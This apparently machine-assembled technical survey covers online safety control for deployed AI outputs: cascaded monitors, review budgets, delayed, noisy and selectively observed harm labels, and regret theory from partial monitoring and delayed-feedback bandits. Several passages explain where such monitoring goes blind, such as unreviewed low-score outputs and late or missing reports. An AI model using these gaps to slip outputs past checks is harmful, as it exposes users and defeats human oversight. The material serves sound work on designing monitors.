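# Online safety control when harm labels are delayed, noisy or rarely observed

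## The problem and the terms it needs

Online safety control is the task of deciding, for each output of a deployed AI system, whether it should reach the user. The operator must decide while the system is running, usually before anyone knows whether the output would do harm. Developers of chatbots and coding agents use automatic monitors for this, often supported by human reviewers. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, for example, describes combining human review with models tuned to detect particular policy violations in real time. The main difficulty is that operators seldom learn soon whether a given output did harm, and for most outputs they never learn.

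### The decision loop

When a request arrives, the system drafts an output. A monitor that uses little compute immediately produces a risk score, which estimates how likely the output is to be harmful. The controller is the rule that turns scores into actions. It can release the output, block it, or send it to review, where a person or a larger model checks it before the final decision. Review takes more time or compute than the monitor. A harm label may arrive later, giving the true answer to whether the output was harmful, 1 if it was and 0 if not.

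OpenAI describes a production loop of this kind in the system card for its GPT-5.6 models. Classifiers read the model's internal activations during generation. If the activations suggest that harmful content may follow, the system pauses the text being sent to the user while a separate check examines it, then either blocks the rest or resumes. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade, in which a lightweight monitor checks everything and, to save compute, a more demanding one checks only what the first escalates. In its technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that classifies content against a written policy, OpenAI says that smaller classifiers select what its internal reasoning model assesses, and that the reasoning model sometimes runs asynchronously so that users don't have to wait for it.

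The more expensive model is a judge, a model that labels outputs in place of a human reviewer. Judges make mistakes, so its verdict is still not a harm label.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models a similar loop mathematically. A query arrives with a language model's answer and a confidence level, and the controller either accepts the answer or defers the query to a queue of human experts. Only deferred answers get labels, and only when an expert reaches them. The paper's model has no block action, and its errors are wrong answers rather than harmful ones, but the feedback has the same structure.

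### A running example

Suppose a service produces 1,000,000 outputs a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, or 100 a day. Reviewers can check 1,000 outputs a day. Only 1 in 20 of the harmful outputs released is ever reported, and the report comes 14 days after release. In a steady state, the operator receives reports of about 5 harmful outputs a day, all released two weeks earlier, and the other 95 are never reported.

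The base rate is the true share of outputs that are harmful, here 0.01%. People who measure it over what users saw call it prevalence. The 0.01% figure is invented, but its size is realistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an initial estimate that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That estimate measures signs of distress in users, not harmful replies, so the base rate of harmful replies in this area could well be lower.

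The nearest comparison for the reporting rate comes from medicine. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* cites a 2006 estimate that only 5% to 10% of adverse drug reactions reach a reporting system. Severe reactions are not reliably reported more often. According to the review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, the Canadian monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, while one Australian hospital reported 71.6% of its severe skin reactions. Because reporting rates vary so widely, multiplying the number of reports by a fixed factor, such as 20, does not give a reliable estimate of the true total.

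### Four defects of the label

Discussions of "poor feedback" often conflate four problems: labels arrive late, labels are wrong, labels appear only after some actions, and harm is so rare that even good labels carry little information. These problems need different remedies. Waiting helps only with late labels, and a second reviewer can catch a wrong label but cannot supply one for an output that no one looked at.

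**Lateness.** In research on data streams, verification latency is the time between a case and its label. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) treats a label that never arrives as having infinite latency, and notes that most of the work it covers assumes that some labels are missing but the rest arrive promptly. *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (2022) found that research on choosing which cases to label also usually assumes no delay. Some delay is hard to avoid with AI systems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that many harms emerge only after developers have built a model into applications and deployed it at scale.

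In the running example, suppose the harm rate triples overnight, from 100 harmful outputs a day to 300. For the next two weeks, reports still arrive at about 5 a day because they concern outputs from before the change. By the time the first report about the new traffic arrives, the system has released 14 × 200 = 2,800 extra harmful outputs.

Labellers make mistakes, and even experts disagree about what counts as a bad output. OpenAI measured 71% to 77% agreement among clinicians who rated model responses in mental health conversations. Two numbers describe a labeller's errors. Recall is the share of harmful outputs that the labeller flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags.

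When harm is rare, even a low false positive rate can make most flags wrong. Over one day of the example, a judge with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would flag 90 of the 100 harmful outputs and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 8% of its flags would be correct, and an operator who treated every flag as correct would estimate the base rate at eleven times its true value. An operator who knows both error rates can correct the estimate, but small errors in those rates can then change the result substantially.

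**Selective feedback.** Whether a label appears can depend on the action. A blocked output does no harm that anyone could observe, a released one gets a label only if somebody reports it, and a reviewed one gets a label fairly soon. The problem is older than language models. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives the examples of a bank, which sees repayment or default only if it makes the loan, and an employer, which sees job performance only after hiring. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical statisticians have studied a related problem, verification bias, since the 1980s. It occurs when a test's accuracy is measured incorrectly because only selected patients go on to the definitive examination.

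**Rarity.** A random audit reviews randomly chosen outputs, and every output has a known, nonzero chance of selection whatever its risk score. In a uniform audit, the simplest kind, every output has the same chance. If the reviewers in the example spend their whole day on a uniform audit, they see one output in a thousand and find an average of 0.1 harmful outputs per day, or one every ten days.

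These labels are prompt, and we can assume they are correct, but there are too few of them to show the tripling reliably. Over a fortnight, the expected number of finds rises from 1.4 to 4.2. An operator who raised the alarm at four or more finds would miss the change about two times in five, and would still get a false alarm in roughly one out of twenty fortnights when the rate had not changed.

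### Weighting the audits

When harm is rare, reviewers can find more of it by checking outputs with high risk scores, but the reviewed outputs then no longer resemble the rest. Inverse probability weighting corrects for this by dividing each observed label by its chance of being observed. If output *i* has label *yᵢ* and chance of review *pᵢ*, the estimated number of harmful outputs is the sum of *yᵢ*/*pᵢ* over the reviewed outputs. An output enters that sum with probability *pᵢ* and then contributes *yᵢ*/*pᵢ*, so its average contribution is *pᵢ* × *yᵢ*/*pᵢ* = *yᵢ*, the same as if every output were reviewed.

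Suppose the risk score sorts a day's outputs into a small suspicious group and a large ordinary one, and the reviewers split their time equally between the two.

| | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Harmful outputs (unknown to the operator) | 60 | 40 |
| Outputs reviewed | 500 | 500 |
| Chance of review | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,980 |
| Harmful outputs found per day, on average | 3 | about 0.02 |
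| Average after weighting | 60 | 40 |

The raw share of harmful outputs among those reviewed is about 0.3%, thirty times the base rate. The weighted total is correct on average, at 100, but very noisy. On most days reviewers find no harmful outputs in the low-score group, and the estimate stays near 60. About one day in fifty, they find one there, which adds 1,980 to the estimate.

If the reviewers instead spend all their time on high-scoring outputs, each of those outputs has a 1 in 10 chance of review. The reviewers find 6 harmful ones on average, and weighting turns these into 60. The estimate would be 60 whether the low-score group held 40 harmful outputs or 4,000. Weighting cannot account for an output that has no chance of review, because that output never enters the sum. Statisticians call the requirement of a nonzero chance positivity. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *A tutorial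 for propensity score weighting methods* that without positivity the quantity of interest can become unidentifiable, meaning that no amount of data of the same kind would settle it. One can still fit a model to the reviewed cases and extrapolate, but Dahabreh et al. (2018) note in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* that the answer then depends heavily on the model being right. A cascade that reviews everything above a threshold and nothing below it has this problem.

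*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, in use at the image-sharing platform Pinterest, that avoids the trap. Each day it draws a sample in which an item's weight is its number of views multiplied by its risk score plus a small constant. The constant gives every item some chance of being reviewed, including those the risk model rates as harmless. The score only affects which items are sampled and is never used as a label, so a worsening risk model tends to widen the error bars rather than bias the estimate. A language model assigns the labels, and the weighting does not correct its mistakes.

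User reports cannot replace audits here, because weighting them requires knowing how likely each output is to be reported. Nobody knows that probability outside an invented example. For some outputs it may be close to zero because, as Dobi and colleagues note, some users do not report content they went looking for.

### Why ordinary supervised learning does not fit

Supervised learning fits a model to labeled past cases and applies it to similar new ones. It assumes that the labels are complete and arrive before the model is needed. In the running example, an operator who waited 14 days and then counted every unreported output as harmless would teach the model that 95 of each day's 100 harmful outputs were harmless. Training only on reviewed outputs avoids that error but introduces another, which *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) formalizes. The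 operator wants P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome Y given the features X, but the model estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), which is also conditional on the earlier decision D having let the outcome be seen.

The controller's decisions also affect the data it receives later. Suppose one in fifty outputs of a new kind is dangerous, but the first ten reviewed are all harmless. A controller that relies on those ten results alone starts releasing every output of that kind. It then receives no more labels from review, so it has little chance of detecting the danger. Saketos and colleagues give this premature optimism as the reason to act on a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the model's reliability, so that doubtful cases keep going to the experts until the evidence is firm.

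A learning system incurs losses while it learns, so theorists judge it by regret rather than by its final accuracy. Regret is the system's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed rule or policy chosen with full knowledge. If the best threshold would let through 30 harmful outputs a day, and a learning controller lets through 50 a day for its first hundred days and 30 a day after that, its regret is 2,000 harmful outputs. *Apple Tasting* (2023) studies learners that see a label only after one of their two possible predictions. It calls a problem learnable when regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

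A policy with low regret can still allow a lot of harm, because even the best available policy may do so. An operator cannot calculate regret from the logs, because regret includes losses from released outputs that nobody labelled.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Theorems give the firmest results, but only under their assumptions. Saketos and colleagues prove tight bounds on regret, assuming that experts are always right and that queries are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Clinicians who agree three times in four don't meet the first assumption, and a coordinated attack would violate the second.

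Benchmark experiments use real text in place of the assumptions. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), for example, tests monitors on conversations in which testers tried to make a model misbehave. Each conversation was already rated for whether the attack succeeded, so the researchers can count a monitor's misses, which an operator cannot do. But the researchers have every label, and the conversations come from people who were deliberately trying to cause misbehavior. OpenAI cautions that error rates on its own deliberately difficult tests do not represent average production traffic.

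Streaming experiments add time and drift. Drift is a change in the inputs, the outputs or the relation between risk score and harm. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), the researchers feed questions to a language model and, from step 200, mix in harder ones that it cannot answer correctly. Because they introduced the change themselves, they know when it began and can time how long each method takes to raise an alarm. Real drift may be slower or partial, or confined to outputs that no one reviews.

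Records from deployed systems cover the relevant traffic but lack most of the harm labels. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 monitors have a recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity, but it measured recall on a test set built from borderline production cases, conversations its investigators selected, and synthetic examples. Measuring recall on live traffic would require counting the harmful outputs that the monitors missed. Incident databases record some harms that got past every check, but they depend on voluntary reports, as Ziosi and colleagues note, and these reports provide no denominator for calculating a rate of harm.

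## Theory of feedback that depends on the action

Partial monitoring is the mathematical theory of repeated decisions in which the feedback may not reveal the loss of the action taken. A safety controller faces this problem when it blocks an output and never learns whether the output was harmful. The central theorem sorts every such problem with finitely many actions and outcomes into one of four classes, by how fast regret grows under the best possible algorithm. The class depends on which actions produce labels and how much loss those actions incur.

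### Losses and feedback as two matrices

In each of the T rounds of a finite partial monitoring game, the learner picks an action from a fixed list and the environment picks an outcome from another fixed list. The loss matrix gives the loss L(a, o) of action a under outcome o. The feedback matrix gives the symbol Φ(a, o), which the learner sees instead of the outcome or the loss. The learner knows both matrices before the game begins.

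Release, block and review make a small game of this kind, with two outcomes: the output is harmful or it is harmless.

| Action | Loss if harmful | Loss if harmless | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| Block | 0 | c | Nothing |
| Review | r | r | The harm label |

The price r covers the reviewer's time and the user's wait. The reviewer then makes the right decision, so no further loss follows.

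Regret here compares the learner with the best single action used in every round. Minimax regret is the expected regret of the best algorithm on the sequence of outcomes that is worst for it. In the standard version, the environment fixes that sequence in advance, so it does not react to the learner.

### Which comparisons the feedback allows

If a share p of outputs is harmful, the average loss is p for releasing an output, c(1 − p) for blocking it and r for reviewing it. An action's cell is the set of values of p at which that action is best. An action is Pareto-optimal if its cell has full dimension, and two Pareto-optimal actions are neighbours if their cells meet in a face one dimension lower. With two outcomes, harmful and harmless, a full-dimensional cell is an interval of positive length, and neighbours have intervals that share an endpoint.

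To find the best action, the learner doesn't need to know what each action costs, only how the costs of neighbours differ. A game is globally observable if, for every pair of neighbours a and b, some function v of actions and symbols satisfies

Σₖ v(k, Φ(k, o)) = L(a, o) − L(b, o) for every outcome o.

A learner that picks action k with probability P(k) can then estimate the difference in loss each round as v(k, symbol)/P(k), which equals the true difference on average. This is inverse probability weighting again, applied to differences rather than to the losses themselves.

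Local observability is stricter than global observability. For each pair of neighbouring actions, the learner must be able to estimate the difference in their losses using only feedback from those two actions and from any others that are also optimal wherever the two tie for best. Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi (2025), in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring*, explain informally that the learner can compare two actions using only actions that perform at least as well as they do. Comparing two nearly optimal actions therefore adds little regret.

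### The classification theorem

| Class | Condition | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | No neighbouring actions, so one action is always best | 0 |
| Easy | Neighbours exist and the game is locally observable | Order √T, up to logarithmic factors |
| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | Order T^(2/3) |
| Hopeless | Not globally observable | Linear in T |

Every finite game falls into one of these classes. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) proved this for almost all games with two outcomes. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) completed the classification for all finite games, including those with "degenerate" actions, which can tie for best but are never the only best action. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) explains that the learner gives up little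 to get information in an easy game, gives up a lot in a hard game, and cannot get the information it needs in a hopeless game.

Antos and colleagues give a test that needs almost no algebra for games with two outcomes. They discard the actions that are never best and order the rest by their loss under one of the outcomes. If two consecutive actions both reveal nothing, the game is hard when some other action, even a discarded one, reveals the outcome, and hopeless when none does.

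With infinitely many outcomes, Di Gennaro and colleagues obtain the same √T and T^(2/3) rates if losses and observations have a linear structure. They report that earlier work, without this structure, found games with regret of roughly T^x for every exponent x from 1/2 to 1.

### The safety game, solved

Release and block have the same average loss when p = c(1 − p), which gives p = c/(1 + c). At that point, each has an average loss of c/(1 + c) per output. Review is therefore the best action for some values of p exactly when r is below c/(1 + c), which is 1/6 when c = 0.2.

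When r = 0.1, release is best if less than 10% of outputs are harmful, review is best between 10% and 50%, and block is best above 50%. Review is therefore a neighbour of both release and block. It also reveals the label, so the operator collects labels when review is the sensible choice. The game is therefore locally observable, and regret is of order √T.

When r = 0.3, review is never the best action, and release and block become neighbours that meet at p = 1/6. The loss from release minus the loss from block is 1 if the output is harmful and −0.2 if it is harmless. The learner can find out which case applies only through review, so it can estimate this difference by setting v(review, harmful) = 1 and v(review, harmless) = −0.2. The game is therefore globally but not locally observable, and regret is of order T^(2/3).

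Lattimore and Szepesvári analyze a spam filter with the same structure, in which a "don't know" action incurs a fixed loss and reveals whether the email is spam. Both kinds of error incur a loss of 1, so the limit on the loss from asking is 1/2. Regret still grows as √T when that loss is exactly 1/2, and if asking incurs no loss, the learner can always ask and have no regret.

Without review or user reports, no action reveals whether an output was harmful, so regret grows linearly with the number of outputs. Suppose that in one world no output is harmful, so the average loss is 0 for releasing an output and 0.2 for blocking it. In a second world, a third of outputs are harmful, so the average loss is about 0.33 for releasing and about 0.13 for blocking. The operator gets the same blank feedback in both worlds, so any algorithm must block the same share of outputs, b, in both. Its average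 regret per output is 0.2b in the first world and 0.2(1 − b) in the second. At least one of these is 0.1 or more, so over a million outputs any algorithm has a regret of at least 100,000 in one of the two worlds.

### When release reveals the harm

Suppose instead that releasing an output always shows whether it was harmful. *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) introduced this kind of one-sided feedback as apple tasting. Antos and colleagues explain the name with an orchard that can taste an apple to find out whether it is rotten, but cannot then sell it.

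In the safety game with r = 0.3, this one change to the feedback matrix restores the √T rate. Release and block are still neighbours, but the feedback from release is now enough to compare them, using v(release, harmful) = 1 and v(release, harmless) = −0.2. The operator can therefore learn without expensive review.

To achieve the better rate, however, the controller must sometimes release a suspicious kind of output to find out whether it has become safe, and a user is harmed if it has not. When labels come from review instead, the operator pays for them. Regret adds the harm and the review expense together, so it does not show how much of the total comes from each.

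The result also requires every harm to be observed. In the running example, users report only 1 harmful output in 20. To model this, we split the harmful outcome into "harmful and reported" and "harmful but unreported". Silence after a release is then consistent with both an unreported harm, for which v(release, silence) should be 1, and no harm, for which it should be −0.2, and no function can take both values. Without review, the game is therefore hopeless again, however many reports come in. With review, it is easy at r = 0.1 and hard at r = 0.3, as before.

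An operator who knew that users report exactly 5% of harms could multiply the reports by 20 and recover the √T rate, with a larger constant. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) makes the general point that restricting the possible outcomes can make a game much easier. But the restriction has to be true, and real reporting rates vary too much for an operator to assume a fixed one.

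The recent paper *Apple Tasting* shows that the Littlestone dimension, a standard measure of how hard a class of rules is to learn online, determines the difficulty even when no rule in the class is perfect. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) proves that when some rule is perfect, any class that can be learned with random choices can also be learned without them. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner also chooses the order of the cases, which a live service can seldom do.

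### Where the two exponents come from

The T^(2/3) rate comes from balancing two losses. Suppose the operator reviews n outputs chosen at random, and each review adds a fixed loss compared with the better of release and block. The reviews then add a loss of order n. The n labels give an estimate of the harmful share with an error of order 1/√n. If the expected losses from release and block differ by less than that, the operator may choose the wrong one and lose up to about 1/√n in each later round, or T/√n in total. The two losses balance when n is of order T^(2/3), and each is then of order T^(2/3).

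The total is of order n + T/√n. Adding reviews raises the first term and lowers the second. The two are equal when n = T^(2/3), where the total is also of order T^(2/3). Antos and colleagues prove that no plan achieves a better rate.

For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000. Ignoring constants, the operator in the hard game reviews 10,000 outputs to estimate the share of harmful outputs to within about 0.01, and the remaining error may add another 10,000 to the regret. In the easy game, the total regret is about 1,000. Halving the average regret per output takes eight times as many rounds in the hard game and four times as many in the easy game.

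The easy game has lower regret because each label adds less regret when the two actions are closer in expected loss. *An adaptive algorithm for finite stochastic partial monitoring* (Bartók, Zolghadr and Szepesvári, 2012) explains why. If two actions differ in expected loss by δ per round, the learner needs about 1/δ² observations to tell them apart. When one of the two actions supplies the observations, each observation adds at most δ to the regret, so learning adds about 1/δ in total. Regret also cannot exceed δT, the regret from choosing the worse action in every round. The smaller of 1/δ and δT is never more than √T.

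When review is expensive, each observation adds a fixed loss, however small δ is. Learning then adds a total loss of about 1/δ², and the smaller of 1/δ² and δT can be as large as T^(2/3). With a million rounds, this happens at δ = 0.01.

The exponent jumps when r passes 1/6, but the operator's losses do not. At r = 0.17, the loss from review is only about 0.003 higher than the loss from release or block at the point where those two tie. In the balancing argument, the minimum total loss grows with the cube root of this excess, so an r just above 1/6 adds little loss over a million rounds.

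### A budget of labels

An operator may have a fixed number of reviews rather than a price for each. *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2004) studies a forecaster that predicts the next item in a sequence and receives the answer only when it requests it, up to a limited number of times. The paper gives matching upper and lower bounds on the excess error for a given number of requests.

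Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also proved that average regret can shrink to zero even if the number of queries grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds. This is a long-run guarantee, so an operator with few reviewers could query at this rate and still learn almost nothing from the first million outputs. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, so the operator might have only 20 labels by then. By the balancing argument, 20 labels leave an error of order 0.2 per round, about as large as the losses that the operator is trying to compare.

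A query is worth more if the answer arrives in time to act on it, as it does when a reviewer decides a case before release. In *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024), a query reveals the best action for the current round. If the learner has n actions, k queries and no other feedback, its regret is at most

2 · min{T√(2 log n / k), T² log n / k²},

provided that k is at least about √(T log T / 2). With two actions and a million rounds, 10,000 queries give a bound of about 13,900, and 100,000 queries give about 140. Regret falls so steeply because the learner beats the fixed action on many of the rounds where it asks, and those gains offset its errors elsewhere. The bound leaves out the cost of the queries, so an operator must add the price of 100,000 reviews before comparing it with the T^(2/3) figure.

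### Abstaining as a permanent policy

In label-efficient prediction, the learner is compared with a rule that always predicts, but a safety system may need to send some cases to review indefinitely because no simple rule can decide them. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) studies this situation. For each case, the learner predicts a label or abstains, and it sees the true label only when it abstains. It is compared with the classifier that abstains least among those in a given finite set that make no mistakes. Such a classifier always exists because the set includes one that always abstains.

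The basic algorithm keeps a list of classifiers with no observed mistakes. If they all agree on a case, it gives their shared answer. If they disagree, it abstains with a small probability q and otherwise gives one of their answers. Each abstention reveals a label, and the algorithm drops every classifier that would have got that case wrong. Random abstentions add about qT cases sent for review. A bad classifier makes about 1/q mistakes before the algorithm drops it.

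With q = T^(−μ), the learner makes about T^μ mistakes and T^(1−μ) more abstentions than its competitor. Gangrade and colleagues prove that the product of these two numbers must be at least of order T, so the trade-off's dependence on T cannot be improved. In a million rounds, ignoring constants, 1,000 mistakes would go with 1,000 extra reviews, and 100 mistakes with 10,000. An operator can choose the balance between mistakes and reviews, which a single regret figure doesn't allow.

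An equal split gives order √T for both, although the general theory would suggest T^(2/3). The improvement depends on competing with an error-free classifier, because one observed mistake is then enough to eliminate a candidate. It also depends on correct labels, since one wrong label could eliminate the best candidate.

The constants in these bounds are large. For 600 classifiers and q = 0.01, the basic algorithm's bound at 99% confidence is over six million mistakes in a million rounds, so it guarantees nothing at that scale. If cases come independently from a fixed distribution, a modified algorithm has a bound of roughly 220,000 expected mistakes.

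In practice, the modified algorithm did much better than its bound. Gangrade and colleagues ran it with 600 classifiers on image recognition and on gas-sensor readings. Every classifier made some mistakes, so they relaxed the elimination rule to tolerate a small error rate. Over 500 rounds, the algorithm's combinations of mistakes and abstentions came close to the best that any of the classifiers could have achieved with every label visible.

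### Adding what the controller knows about each output

The basic safety game treats all outputs alike, so it compares the controller only with the best single action, which is a very weak standard. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the best single action is to release everything, unless the loss from wrongly blocking an output is less than about 1/10,000 of the loss from a harm. With c = 0.2, a controller that released everything, including all 100 harmful outputs each day, would have zero regret.

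Contextual partial monitoring corrects this by giving the learner information about each case before it acts, such as a risk score or the text itself. Regret is then measured against a policy that picks the best action given the true probability of harm in each context. *Efficient Contextual Partial Monitoring with General Function Approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, October 2026) gave the first computationally efficient algorithms for this problem that achieve the optimal rates with flexible prediction models. Their regret is again of order √T in easy games and T^(2/3) in hard ones, multiplied by terms that reflect how difficult the prediction model is to learn.

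The method fits a model to past contexts, actions and feedback to estimate the probability of each outcome. In hard games, the learner usually takes the action that looks best, but with a small probability it picks one at random. In easy games, it tries each other action with a probability that falls as that action's estimated loss rises above that of the best-looking one. In the safety game with expensive review, the unmodified method would sometimes randomly release an output that the model predicts is dangerous. Only review is informative in that game, so an operator could limit exploration to review.

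The guarantees assume that the true relation between context and outcome belongs to the class of models that the learner can fit. The game must be globally observable, with no degenerate or duplicate actions, and the loss and feedback matrices must be the same in every context. Contexts may arrive in any order, even an adversarial one, but the probability of harm in a given context must stay fixed.

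These conditions are hard for a safety monitor to meet. A new kind of attack may change what a given risk score means. A fixed loss matrix also assigns the same loss to a mistake about an insult as to a mistake about instructions for a weapon, unless the operator lists them as separate outcomes. Balagopalan and colleagues raise the same concern about their own application, where the loss from a wrong answer may depend on how important the prompt is.

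That application is an apple tasting problem. A router either serves a weak language model's answer or pays to query a strong one, and only the query shows whether the two agree. Balagopalan and colleagues tested nine penalties for a wrong answer on 12,648 cached yes-or-no questions. Their method had a lower average total loss than an established algorithm based on confidence intervals. However, they tuned every method with hindsight knowledge of the losses, which operators don't have. A simple method that explores first and then commits also performed competitively, despite its worse theoretical rate. Balagopalan and colleagues attribute that method's performance to the small amount of data relative to the 138 features of each prompt.

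### How far the rates reach

The rates describe the worst case, which in the safety game with r = 0.3 is a harmful share near 1/6. If the share is 1%, release has an expected loss of 0.01 and block has 0.198, and a few dozen random reviews are usually enough to show that release is better. Bartók and colleagues built an algorithm that benefits from such easier cases. Even in a hard game, its regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, if outcomes come independently from a fixed distribution away from the boundaries that make the game hard. The algorithm doesn't need to know in advance that the distribution is away from them.

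A better exponent does not guarantee a better result in practice. In simulations by Bartók and colleagues, an older algorithm with a √T guarantee still performed worse than one with a T^(2/3) guarantee after ten million rounds, because its constant was larger. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) notes that the classification describes only how regret depends on T, and that the bounds then available for easy games contained constants that could be arbitrarily large. Later algorithms removed those constants, according to Di Gennaro and colleagues.

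People may also adapt to the decision rule, which a worst-case sequence fixed in advance does not capture. *Strategic Apple Tasting*, by Harris, Podimata and Wu, models people who change their inputs to get a favourable decision, as loan applicants or attackers might. If people arrive at random, its algorithm keeps regret over T rounds at order √T, up to logarithmic factors. If an adversary chooses who arrives, the paper's bound is of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)), where d is the number of features. With ten features and a million rounds, this expression is over 300,000.

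Regret also compares a controller's total loss over the whole period with that of one fixed rule. Suppose the harmful share is 1% for half the period and 50% for the other half, with c = 0.2. Blocking everything gives an average loss of 0.149 per output, which is lower than the loss from releasing everything. Releasing in the first half and blocking in the second would reduce the average to 0.055. A controller could therefore have no regret against the best single action and still lose nearly three times as much as necessary.

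The theory is least useful for a single irreversible harm. A regret of 1,000 in a million rounds counts as excellent in this theory, but it could consist of 1,000 additional serious harms. A natural response is to weight the losses. If one harm is 1,000 times worse than first assumed, then in units of that harm c falls from 0.2 to 0.0002, and the share of harmful cases above which blocking is better than releasing falls from 1/6 to about 1 in 5,000. An operator can also list minor and severe harms as separate outcomes with different losses. This weighting rightly makes the controller much more cautious.

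But weighting severe harms more heavily does not guarantee that none will occur. Multiplying the largest loss by 1,000 also multiplies the standard regret bound by 1,000, so the bound still allows about as many severe harms as before. To rule out even one extra harm, total regret would have to stay below the loss from a single harm, however long the system ran.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore changes the objective. It defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, multiplies the chances of avoiding one in each round, and requires the total shortfall against a mentor to approach zero. If a learner takes an extra risk of 1 in 100,000 in each of a million rounds, its ordinary, additive regret is only 10, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 1 in 22,000.

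The first result is that a learner who asks the mentor in a vanishing share of rounds is, in the worst case, nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor would certainly avoid one. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a slight risk, and advice about one section reveals nothing about the others. There are far more sections than questions, so the learner must guess in most of them, and the slight risks add up.

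The learner can succeed under stronger assumptions, namely that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, and that advice about one input remains nearly as good for similar inputs. The learner follows a standard online algorithm, occasionally asks the mentor at random, and always asks when an input is unlike those it has asked about. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) applies the same idea where actions can permanently change the environment.

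Plaut and colleagues prove that the shortfall in the chance of avoiding catastrophe and the share of rounds with questions then approach zero, but more slowly when the inputs have more dimensions. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds for a million rounds with one-dimensional inputs are about 100,000 questions and a shortfall of about 0.01. With ten-dimensional inputs, they are about 720,000 questions and a shortfall of 0.52.

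## Theory of delayed feedback

Standard partial monitoring assumes that the feedback from one action arrives before the next decision. Most theory on feedback that arrives later, as harm reports do, concerns the multi-armed bandit. In this model, a learner picks one of K actions in each of T rounds and sees only that action's loss. It has to try every action often enough to find the best one, but each trial of a worse action adds to its regret.

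Suppose an operator answers each request with one of two versions of a model, and the loss is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. With a delay of d, the loss from round t arrives at round t + d, marked with its round number, after the operator has made d more decisions without it. In the running example, with a million outputs a day and reports after 14 days, d is 14 million. The basic results assume that every label eventually arrives, including "harmless", which users never send.

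### Running an ordinary algorithm on late labels

Operators can often reuse an algorithm built for immediate feedback. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) wraps such an algorithm in a second program that stores late labels separately for each action. When the inner algorithm picks an action, the wrapper checks for a stored label for it. If there is one, the wrapper passes it to the inner algorithm, which picks again before the service acts. Otherwise, the service keeps taking the chosen action until a label for it arrives.

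The inner algorithm runs as it would without delay. The wrapper works if each action's losses are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, because an action's labels are then interchangeable. For each action i, the wrapper adds at most Δᵢ × Gᵢ to the expected regret, where Δᵢ is the action's average extra loss compared with the best action and Gᵢ is the expected maximum number of its labels outstanding at once.

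When losses can change arbitrarily, an algorithm cannot use last month's label in place of today's. For that case, Joulani and colleagues run many copies of the algorithm. Each copy makes a decision and waits for its label before deciding again, so the number of copies, M, is one more than the largest number of labels outstanding at once. If one copy has regret of at most f(T) after T rounds, M copies together have regret of at most M × f(T/M). A regret bound of order √T for an easy partial monitoring game therefore becomes √(MT), and one of order T^(2/3) for a hard game becomes M^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

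In the running example, M is about 14 million, and each copy makes only about seven decisions over 100 days. The guarantee still holds, but a copy can learn almost nothing from seven labels about an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

*A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) provides newer wrappers for continuous actions when the losses are convex. It splits regret into the regret the inner algorithm would have without delay and a part that reflects how far its choices drift while labels are outstanding.

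### What delay adds to regret

*Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) gives the first algorithm that matches the known lower bounds for both stable and adversarial losses, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm doesn't require advance information about which kind of loss it will face.

| Losses | Regret, up to constants and small logarithmic factors |
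|---|---|
| Independent draws from fixed distributions | Σ (log T)/Δᵢ + σ × (average Δ) |
| Any sequence fixed in advance | √(KT) + √D |

The first sum runs over the actions worse than the best one, σ is the largest number of labels outstanding at once, and D is the sum of all delays.

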